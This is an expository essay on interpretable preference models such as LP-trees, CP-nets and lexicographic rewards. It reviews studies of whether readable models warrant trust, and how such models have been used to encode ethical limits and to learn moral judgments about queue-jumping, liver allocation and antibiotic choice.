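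*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in terms of a *contract*, something specific that a person expects the model to do. She trusts the model if she believes it will do this and accepts the risk that it won't. For example, a shopper might trust a tree to rank laptops as she would, but not to warn her about an unreliable brand. If she has nothing to lose in a preference game, there is no trust to measure, so asking her afterwards whether she trusts the model reveals little.

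Trust is *warranted* if the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. We can check this by making the model worse and seeing whether trust falls. Suppose a shopper trusts a shop's recommendations because the tree diagram looks professional. She would trust them just as much if the shop had accidentally reversed her ranking of prices, so her trust is unwarranted even if the tree is accurate.

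Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Trust is *intrinsic* when the person understands how the model really reaches its results and this matches her idea of good reasoning. It is *extrinsic* when it comes from the model's record. Similarly, a patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, or one whose diagnoses have long been correct.

Readability isn't enough for intrinsic trust, because a layperson may be able to follow a small decision tree about a specialist subject without knowing whether its steps make sense. People are better placed to judge a model of their own preferences. Most have some idea of what they want in a laptop, for example, although the reasons they give may not be the ones behind their choices.

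Reading a model can also help a person decide when to trust it. Suppose a tree gets 95% of comparisons between minivans right but only 55% of those between sedans. If both kinds are equally common, its overall accuracy is 75%, which doesn't tell a buyer when to follow it. If the program also shows that the sedan branch was learned from two choices, she has a reason to follow the tree on minivans and think for herself about sedans.

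### What people want from a machine's reasoning

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public in the United States about who should receive a donated kidney, whether or not they had experience of kidney allocation. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee, compared three pairs of patients, explained their choices, and then discussed whether AI should help with such decisions.

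One participant, P8, worried that AI systems might have different priorities because they "don't think like a human. They don't think like me". Cousins and colleagues quote this remark to support models that follow people's own reasoning. But other participants liked AI because it might reason differently from them. Five thought it could be more objective or impartial, and three thought it could avoid human biases. P3 hoped that following a computer's answer would remove the guilt of choosing. Of the 20 participants, 13 thought AI could be useful, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with significant human oversight.

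The participants described several kinds of rule:

- *Thresholds.* Some cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. Half of the participants used thresholds or similar simplifications.
- *Ignoring small differences.* P18 dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time and decided on years of life gained.
- *An order of importance.* P4 looked at years of life first, and at dependents only if the years were close.
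- *One prominent feature.* Eight participants settled a difficult comparison this way.
- *Points.* P15 counted three advantages for one patient and two for the other, and gave some of them extra weight.

P4's order of importance is close to Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, and a flat list with years of life in bands would approximate it. However, P4 also used points in difficult cases. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of decision strategies, many said that adding up weighted features came closest to their own, although they couldn't give exact weights. A lexicographic tree would therefore match how some participants said they decided, but for others it would match only some decisions. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, so a tree that matched their reasoning at the start might not have matched it at the end.

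No one in the study saw a learned model, so we don't know whether a readable one would have reassured P8. It could also reduce trust. Several participants thought a patient's criminal record should play no part, and they would object to a tree that included it. If their objection is sound, their distrust is warranted, which Jacovi and colleagues also count as a benefit of explanation.

### Can people predict a model they can read?

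Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out by hand what three models would answer. One was a decision tree, one was a logistic regression and one was a small neural network. Participants followed the tree as a diagram and did the arithmetic for the other two on a worksheet. They then predicted the answer to a slightly changed case without a new worksheet. The table covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly:

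| Model | Original case right | Changed case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The tree was clearly the easiest to follow, but the answers were only yes or no, so we would expect a score of 77% if 54% of people could run the tree and the rest guessed. Accuracy also fell as trees required more steps. Slack and colleagues mention six other experiments, on sets of if-then rules, in which complexity slowed people down but had no significant effect on accuracy.

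An LP-tree may be easier to follow than these trees, which tested unlabelled numbers. If each attribute has four equally common values, a reader needs to check only 1.3 attributes on average to see which of two random options the tree ranks higher. But she has to follow both options at once, and nobody seems to have measured how often people do this correctly.

Showing people more of a model can also make its predictions harder to anticipate. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. All versions made the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

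In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments. Most then tried to predict the model's price for new ones, but about a fifth had no model and only estimated the prices. People who saw the two-feature formula made the most accurate predictions, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, but a second experiment with 750 people gave the same result. This is a reason to be wary of showing someone a complete tree with a hundred nodes.

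### Noticing mistakes

The apartment model obviously overvalued bathrooms, adding $350,000 for each one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore ended the test with apartments that had one bedroom and two or three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. If reading a model helps people find its mistakes, participants who could see the formula should have corrected these prices more than those who could not.

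People who saw the model's formula corrected its price for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who saw only its predictions. The same happened in the second experiment, where all prices were a tenth as high. The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout, and that people who could predict the model's price had also anchored on it.

Two further experiments fit this explanation. In one, 1,000 people gave their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw any model, and those who saw the formula no longer did worse. In the other, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that certain apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the price when they saw no warning, but there was no significant difference when they did.

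These results come from linear formulas, and the researchers note that trees or rule lists might give different ones. Still, both remedies are easy to use with an LP-tree. The program can ask for the person's own choice before showing its recommendation. It can also warn her when an option has a combination of values that is missing from her record, or when very few of her choices support the rule behind the recommendation.

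Noticing a mistake is useful only if the user responds correctly. The apartment participants could change one price at a time, but a user of ILPref changes a rule. Since the top attribute decides most pairs, wrongly changing it does much more damage than wrongly rejecting one recommendation.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

On ordinary apartments, participants followed the two-feature formula no more closely than they followed the hidden eight-feature model, although in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in the formula, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their estimates would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's prices.

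More recent work has found that explanations can make people accept advice more often whether or not it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the system's output for each source separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed.

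When participants could see that the sources agreed, they followed the advice more often, even though agreement was no sign that it was correct. Seeing the sources disagree did not change their decisions. Written explanations made their decisions more accurate, but Mishra and colleagues found that the explanations also led participants to accept more advice, whether or not it was correct. Since three-quarters of the advice was correct, participants could improve their results by accepting more of it, without getting better at recognising bad advice.

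A forest of LP-trees could mislead people in a similar way. A report that 95% of the trees prefer a car sounds like many independent opinions, but all the trees may have learned from the same few choices. The size of the majority may still be informative, unlike the agreement in the experiment, so the designer should check how often majorities of that size are right before displaying them.

Explanations seem to help more when they make advice easy to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while links to sources helped people accept the correct suggestions and reject the incorrect ones. In a preference model, the closest equivalent to a source is the person's own past choices, so showing her the choices a rule was learned from may be more useful than describing the rule.

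The overall evidence is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice in the right cases. Attempts to help people do this had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Most participants were novices, so experts might respond differently.

None of the studies of LP-trees, forests or CP-nets discussed so far measured trust, or whether people relied on the models in the right cases. Allen, Moussa and Liu cite two papers when they call such models intuitive, but one argues for doing experiments with people and the other tests predictive accuracy. Kramer's finding comes closer to measuring trust, but it shows only that transparency can increase consumers' acceptance of recommendations, not that it helps them reject bad ones.

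### A legible rule or a good record

Given these results, one could reasonably argue that a shopper should ignore the tree diagram and judge the model by how often it has predicted her choices correctly. We trust many experts because of their records, without following their reasoning. People can also approve a rule because it sounds plausible, or reject good advice because they overestimate their own judgement. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

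This is good advice if her future choices resemble the ones in the test. Jacovi and colleagues point out that trusting a model's record means trusting the evaluation that produced it. The test cases must resemble future cases, the answers must be accurate, and the measure must match what the person wants from the model.

Suppose a model correctly predicted 190 of a shopper's 200 held-out choices between new laptops, and the shop then starts selling refurbished ones without a warranty. Whatever kind of model it is, its 95% accuracy was measured only on new laptops. But if the model is a flat list with price first and no attribute for the warranty, anyone who reads it can see that it will rank the cheap refurbished laptops first, and the shopper can object before she buys one.

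The apartment experiments seem to undermine this reply, because the apartments with too many bathrooms were also a new kind of option, and seeing the formula didn't help people correct their prices. But the researchers found this weakness by reading the formula, and they say it would have been harder to find in a black box. They were looking for cases where the model would fail, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. A readable rule seems more useful for deliberate inspection than for catching mistakes during everyday use.

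For a shop whose range hardly changes, a good record on recent choices is therefore the better reason to trust a model. When new kinds of options arrive, the old record is weak evidence of how well the model will handle them, so someone should read the rule and check it for problems. The designer can then test the model on the new options and start a new record.

### What a designer should measure

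A questionnaire about trust won't show whether a readable model helps, since people can report more confidence without using the model any better. A designer should measure how well people use the model, and compare those who see the tree with those who see only its recommendations.

To test whether a person can predict the model, the designer shows her the tree and two options and asks which option the tree ranks higher. If the tree matches her own choices 85% of the time, she could score 85% by picking the option she prefers, without looking at the tree. The test should therefore include many pairs that she and the tree rank differently.

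To measure how many errors people catch, the designer reverses one order of values in some people's trees and asks everyone to look for mistakes. Reports from people with unaltered trees show how often people see a mistake that isn't there. The designer should also hide some errors among ordinary recommendations, because people may miss errors in daily use that they would find if asked to look. If people accept as many recommendations from an altered tree as from an unaltered one, their trust is unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' test. People must have something at stake, so the designer could give them one of the products they choose.

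*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of how much people rely on a model. *Switch fraction* is how often people change their first answer to match the advice, and *weight of advice* is how far they move towards it. If someone values an apartment at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and changes their estimate to $1 million, the weight is 0.5. Neither measure shows whether people should rely on the model, so the designer has to count *over-reliance* (accepting wrong advice) separately from *under-reliance* (rejecting right advice).

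With preferences, the person's own taste determines which advice is right. The designer should count only the pairs on which she gave the same answer twice before seeing the model, although those will tend to be her easier decisions. A more realistic test would also have her choose one laptop from fifty with the model's help and ask her a few weeks later whether she would choose it again.

Here are possible results for 40 recommendations, each between two options:

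| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and tree |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 21 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Good decisions | 27 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

People make four more good decisions with the tree, but only because the model is right three times out of four. The tree raises acceptance of right and wrong recommendations equally, by 20 percentage points. If the model were right half the time and people accepted its advice at the same rates, 65% of their decisions would be good with or without the tree. If it were right less than half the time, showing them the tree would make their decisions worse.

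## Using these models to learn human values

Some researchers want to use these models in software that makes or advises on moral decisions, such as who should get a donated liver. Mistakes in such decisions do far more harm than recommending the wrong laptop, which a shopper can return, and the people harmed are often not the ones whose choices the program learned from.

The attributes are also harder to agree on than a laptop's price. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied queue-jumping and had to decide whether each queue-jumper wanted the "main service" of the queue. At a deli, they decided that buying a soda counted as the main service and asking for a new spoon did not. They acknowledge that someone else might count anything the cashier provides. A program that learns from such labels also learns the researchers' view of what a queue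 is for.

The program may also have to act in situations that nobody thought of when collecting the data. *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, gives the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. Read literally, the rule keeps out ambulances and wheelchairs but may let in drones.

### Ethical limits as a second CP-net

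One way to limit what software does for a person is to write two CP-nets over the same attributes, one for her preferences and one for ethical principles, laws or company policy. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, propose measuring how far apart two such nets are. They go through every pair of options and add up these costs:

- 0 if both nets rank the pair the same way, or neither ranks it.
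- 1 if the nets rank it in opposite ways.
- A penalty of at least 0.5 but less than 1 if only one net ranks it.

Dividing the total by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks gives 0 for identical nets and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

Suppose an employee prefers flying to taking the train, and first class to standard. Her employer wants to cut emissions, so its net puts the train above the plane, but it agrees with her about first class. Neither net has arrows. With a penalty of 0.5, the six pairs of trips give these costs:

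| Trips compared | Employee's net | Employer's net | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-class and standard flight | first class | first class | 0 |
| First-class and standard train | first class | first class | 0 |
| First-class flight and train | flight | train | 1 |
| Standard flight and train | flight | train | 1 |
| First-class flight and standard train | flight | undecided | 0.5 |
| Standard flight and first-class train | undecided | train | 0.5 |

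The distance is 3/6 = 0.5.

Comparing every pair soon takes too long, about 33 seconds with nine attributes, so Loreggia and colleagues give two approximations that take about 27 milliseconds. The first turns each net into a complete ranking, using one order of attributes for both nets, and counts the pairs that the two rankings reverse. In the travel example, this gives 0.67 if the type of transport comes first and 0.33 if the class does, so the result depends on an order of importance that neither the employee nor the employer stated. The second approximation works from the rows that differ and needs no such order. In the same example it gives 0.5, which equals the exact distance.

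They tested both on random nets with two to nine attributes. When used to decide which of two nets was closer to a third, the first approximation was wrong about 9% of the time and the second about 13%. They also report an average error of no more than 10%, but overestimates cancel underestimates in their formula, so individual errors may be larger.

Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *CPMETRIC*, trained a neural network to estimate the distance instead. Two copies of an encoder each turn one CP-net into a list of numbers, and further layers estimate the distance from the two lists. They trained the network on pairs of random CP-nets whose exact distance they had already calculated. With seven attributes, its average error was about 0.025 and it took 0.14 milliseconds, compared with 0.037 and 4.65 milliseconds for the second approximation.

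That speed matters to someone comparing millions of nets, but it hardly matters for checking one person against one set of principles. The training data contained few pairs of nearly identical nets, so if the designer allows only small departures from the ethical net, the estimate has to be accurate where the neural network had the fewest examples. Its estimate is also harder to check by hand than a count of differing rows.

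When preferences and ethical priorities conflict, Loreggia and colleagues want the priorities to take precedence. They suggest that the distance could help a system find decisions that comply better, but they don't set out a procedure. A simple one would give the person her favourite option if the distance is below some limit, and otherwise work down her ranking to an option close enough to the ethical net's best one. The employee's favourite is a first-class flight. Her net ranks the first-class train journey just below it, which is the employer's favourite, so the program would book the train.

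A single number is a poor safety check, however, because it counts every pair equally. In a net with ten two-valued attributes, one row of a table with three parents decides 64 of the 5,120 swap pairs. If that row is about giving a drug to a patient who is allergic to it, a system's net could get it wrong and still be very close to the ethical net. Two nets can also be some distance apart and have the same best option, if they differ only in rows that don't apply to it. A designer should also compare the two nets' best options, which is quick for nets without cycles, and have someone read the rows that differ.

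### When people accept queue-jumping

The employer in the travel example could write its priorities down. Moral rules are harder to write down because people make many exceptions to them. Awad and colleagues studied these exceptions by asking people when it is acceptable to jump a queue. They recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check.

Each participant read about one place: a deli, a bathroom or airport security. Across the three places there were 25 reasons for going to the front. At the deli, for example, one customer had dropped his spoon, another was diabetic and urgently needed sugar, and a third just wanted a sandwich. Participants answered yes or no to whether each person could skip the queue. They also rated how likely the situation was and how skipping would affect the queue-jumper, the first, middle and last person waiting, and the queue as a whole.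 Finally, they answered a question about what would happen if everyone in that situation jumped the queue, a kind of reasoning psychologists call *universalization*.

The share of participants who said yes varied widely with the reason for skipping the queue. A simple rule, such as letting people skip the queue unless they want the main service, didn't explain the pattern. Answers to the universalization question correlated most strongly with the verdicts. How much worse off others would be had a clear effect, but how much the queue-jumper would benefit did not. Participants also judged queue-jumping at the airport differently from queue-jumping at the other two places.

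Awad and colleagues take the graded results as a first hint that people weren't using a simple rule. But if 60% of participants say yes, each participant may be following a simple rule that differs from other people's. The researchers could check this by fitting a model to each participant, although each participant at the airport made only six judgments.

The ratings don't prove that people reasoned from consequences either. Someone might decide that the diabetic may go first and then rate the harm to others as small. Half the participants rated the consequences before giving their verdicts and half afterwards, and the order made no significant difference. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the consequences when they decided, but the result is also consistent with people judging first and finding reasons later.

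To model the verdicts, Awad and colleagues extended CP-nets. An ordinary CP-net only has attributes that a person can have preferences about, and nobody in the study was choosing between an airport and a deli. Their *SEP-nets* (for scenario, evaluation and preference) add two kinds of variable, and reach a verdict in three steps:

1. Fix the scenario, meaning the place and the reason for skipping the queue.
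2. Estimate the consequences in that scenario, such as the effect on the last person waiting.
3. Look up the preferred verdict in a table, given the scenario and the estimates.

An arrow can also run directly from the scenario to the verdict. The direct arrow represents a quick judgment, such as never letting anyone skip the queue at an airport, while the path through the estimates represents slower thinking.

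In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, a short summary of the journal paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) compare how well SEP-nets and standard learning programs predict participants' verdicts. The best SEP-net and XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, both got 78.7% right, compared with 76.5% for a random forest and 71.2% for a support vector machine. The abstract says that the SEP-net outperforms standard methods, but it only matched XGBoost on accuracy. It did train in a fifth of the time.

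The winning version groups each rating's values into four bands, so a full table for the six ratings that affected the verdict would have 4,096 rows for each place. The participants gave only about 2,500 verdicts in total, assuming the three groups were of equal size, so most rows would have no data. The diagram of arrows is easy to follow, but nobody could read the whole table that determines the verdict.

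The model also can't handle new exceptions. It represents a person's reason for wanting an exception as a variable with 25 possible values, so it has no data from which to estimate the consequences of a 26th. A program could ask a language model to judge the new case, and *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) explores how well language models account for human moral judgment, using scenarios about queues, such as one in which a person was given a rotten apple. But the program would then depend on a much less readable model in the cases where people most need to check it.

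Awad and colleagues describe their work as a study of what people think is right, not of what is right. A system that follows most people's verdicts would reproduce any prejudice they have about who deserves to go first.

### Rewards in order of priority

A system that acts over time, such as one that plans a course of treatment, needs to compare whole sequences of events. The usual approach is to learn a *reward*, a formula that gives each outcome a number, and train the system to get as much of it as possible. The reward can be learned from people's comparisons of outcomes, assuming that they usually prefer the one with the higher number. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) instead presents a way to learn several rewards in order of priority. A lower reward counts only when the outcomes are nearly tied on every reward above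 it.

The model is a noisy version of the shopper who ignored small price differences. If outcome A scores *d* points more than B on a reward, the probability that A is clearly better on that reward is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*d* − ε))).

Here ε is the tolerance for near-ties, and a larger α makes choices more consistent. A has more than an even chance of being clearly better only if *d* is greater than ε. The same formula with the two outcomes swapped gives the probability that B is clearly better, and the remaining probability is the chance of a near-tie. With two rewards, the probability of choosing A is the chance that A is clearly better on the first reward, plus the chance of a near-tie on the first multiplied by the chance that A is clearly better on the second. The program adjusts the rewards and tolerances together to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible.

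The first experiment simulated cancer treatment. Chemotherapy shrinks a tumour but also lowers the white blood cell count. The simulated clinicians preferred treatments that kept the average count above five and, among those, the ones that made the tumour smallest. The program learned from 1,000 comparisons between treatment histories, then predicted 1,000 new comparisons, getting 92.4% right with ordered rewards and 89.1% with a single reward. The researchers then trained treatment plans on the learned rewards. Judged by the true preferences, the plan from the ordered rewards was better than the clinicians' own treatment 71.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the plan from a single reward and 75.1% for the best possible plan.

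The simulated clinicians were fairly easy to beat because they chose at random half the time. The true preferences also had the form the new method assumes. When the true preferences came from a single reward, Hüyük and colleagues still got the best results with two ordered rewards, but the advantage was smaller.

The second experiment used real data on liver transplants in the United States, covering 4,070 patients, 3,942 organs and about 2.5 million comparisons between the patient who got a liver and others who were waiting. Hüyük and colleagues described each patient by need (how soon they would die without a transplant) and benefit (how many extra days they would live with the liver). In the single reward, one day of need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit. The ordered rewards put need first, with a tolerance of about 65 days.

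Here is what the two learned formulas predict for patients A and B:

| | Chance that A gets the liver, single reward | Chance that A gets the liver, ordered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Equal need; A would gain 100 more days | 70% | 70% |
| B's need is greater by 90 days; A would gain 300 more days | 79% | 42% |

The models agree on the first pair and favour different patients in the second. Need does take priority in Hüyük and colleagues' formula, but much more loosely than "need first" suggests. When the other patient would benefit much more, a difference in need of just over 65 days gives the patient in greater need only a roughly even chance of getting the liver, although Hüyük and colleagues write that any difference above 65 days guarantees it. If the gap in benefit is 300 days, the difference in need has to reach about 225 days before the chance is 90%. When two patients have exactly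 the same need, the formula treats them as tied only 42% of the time and otherwise picks a winner on need at random.

It also matches the rules that were already in force. In the US, patients are offered a liver according to how sick they are, and their clinicians can then turn it down to wait for one that would do them more good. Recovering this known order is a good test of the method, but it isn't evidence that doctors, patients or the public think need should come first.

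### What an order adds to a single score

People can dispute an explicit order. A transplant committee can read that need comes before benefit and ask whether it agrees, and a researcher can look for a pair of patients that would contradict the order. Under a single reward, enough benefit can outweigh any difference in need. The committee may want that, but if it doesn't, the exchange rate between need and benefit is the main concern, because training a system to maximise the reward will push it towards outcomes that exploit that rate.

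A strict order has the opposite fault, because if safety comes first without any tolerance, even a tiny gain in safety outweighs any loss of benefit. This is the trade-off objection again, with more at stake. A tolerance fixes this, but Hüyük and colleagues show that it can make the model's preferences circular, like those of the shopper with the three laptops. The system then has no best outcome to aim for.

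LP-trees and CP-nets also need someone to name the attributes first. Ordered rewards avoid this in principle, since the program can learn what each reward measures. But the liver model is readable because Hüyük and colleagues restricted it to two named quantities. If each reward were a large neural network, people would know that the first outranks the second without knowing what either measures.

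The same difficulty affects reward models for language models, which usually give a whole answer one score. More readable designs score the answer separately on named qualities, such as accuracy and politeness, or check it against a written list of criteria. Most then add the results, which makes them additive models. A design that changes the weights with the type of request has something like conditional importance, and a criterion that can veto an answer works like the top attribute of an LP-tree. But these designs rarely have a complete order of importance, or a CP-net's preference tables, which hold all else equal.

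Their attributes are also less clear-cut. A car's transmission is either manual or automatic, but another neural network usually has to score how accurate or polite an answer is, and reading the weights doesn't reveal how it does so. Swap pairs are also hard to make, because rewriting an answer to be more polite may make it longer or vaguer. So these models have named parts, as lexicographic trees and CP-nets do, but a person can't work out their results by hand.

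### Learning priorities from antibiotic guidelines

Medical guidelines seem a better source of values than everyday choices because experts have thought the guidelines through. In *Learning Preferences in Lexicographic Choice Logic*, Sedki, Boudegzdame and colleagues (2023) learned a rule from antibiotic guidelines. Their data list seven yes-or-no features of each drug, such as high efficacy, serious side effects and taste, along with its rank (first choice, second choice, third choice or not recommended).

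Their rules put two conditions in order. A drug that meets both ranks first, one that meets only the first condition ranks second, and one that meets only the second ranks third. A drug that meets neither is unacceptable. For the first condition, the program looks for features shared by the drugs ranked first and second but not by the others. For the second, it looks for features that then set the top-ranked drugs apart. For pharyngitis (a sore throat), it learned these conditions:

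1. The drug is convenient to take and has no serious side effects.
2. The drug is convenient to take and has no ecological adverse effects, meaning a low risk of promoting resistance.

The rule gave 91% of the drugs their correct rank. Sedki and colleagues conclude that this kind of logic is fully suited to modelling experts' reasoning, and they attribute the errors to inconsistencies in the data. But they measured accuracy on the same drugs the program learned from. The figure also depends on how many drugs the guidelines reject. If the guidelines rejected 80% of the drugs, a rule that rejected every drug would be 80% accurate.

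Because the rule is short, a doctor can quickly find its problems. Both conditions require convenience, so the rule rejects every inconvenient drug, even if nothing else would work. The rule also omits efficacy, perhaps because the effective drugs for a sore throat happen to be convenient, so the program could reproduce the ranks without it. This omission doesn't mean the experts are indifferent to whether a drug works. But the rule would rank a useless new drug first if it were convenient and free of both kinds of harm.

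### Habits, mistakes and corrections

The antibiotic rule relies on a feature that accompanies good choices but doesn't make them good. Another problem is that people's choices may not be good even by their own standards. A doctor may prescribe a drug out of habit, or because she is tired. More data doesn't help distinguish a habit from a value, because a habit also produces the same choice every time.

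Asking people to compare results helps somewhat. In the cancer simulation, a program that copied the clinicians' treatment also copied many of their errors, but one that learned from an expert's comparisons of whole treatment histories could find better plans than any clinician had followed. The liver comparisons don't have this advantage because Hüyük and colleagues inferred them from who actually got each organ, so they mix clinicians' judgment with the allocation rules and whatever else affected the decision.

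A person who can correct the model can point out habits she doesn't endorse. If a doctor sees that her tree puts convenience above side effects, she can say that this describes her busy afternoons rather than her priorities. The program should then keep both versions, as with the car buyer's choices and statements. She can also check the list of attributes for omissions. For example, none of the seven antibiotic features covers whether the patient is allergic to the drug.

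But she can correct only what she recognises as wrong. If she learned the habit in training and all her colleagues share it, she will probably approve the rule. She may also reject an accurate rule because it is unflattering. Her approval is therefore a weak reason to trust the rule unless she would have objected to a worse one. A designer can test this by showing her an altered rule. She should also judge concrete cases, including some where the rule gives a result she might find hard to defend.

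Even a correction that expresses her values perfectly doesn't settle a moral question that affects other people. Patients waiting for a liver, or people standing in a queue, may want different rules from the person whose choices trained the model. A laptop buyer can correct her own tree as she likes, but someone has to decide who may correct a model that allocates livers. With readable rules, two groups can at least see exactly where they disagree. For example, a doctor and a patient group whose CP-nets differ in four rows can discuss those rows.

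Some cases will still be missing from everyone's data. An LP-tree that includes every attribute will rank any two options, including ones unlike anything it learned from. A CP-net may leave two such options unranked. That is inconvenient in a sandwich robot but useful when the options are morally serious, because the system can stop and ask someone. But a CP-net also ranks many pairs that nobody considered, so the designer should make the system ask whenever an option has a combination of attribute values that is missing from the data.
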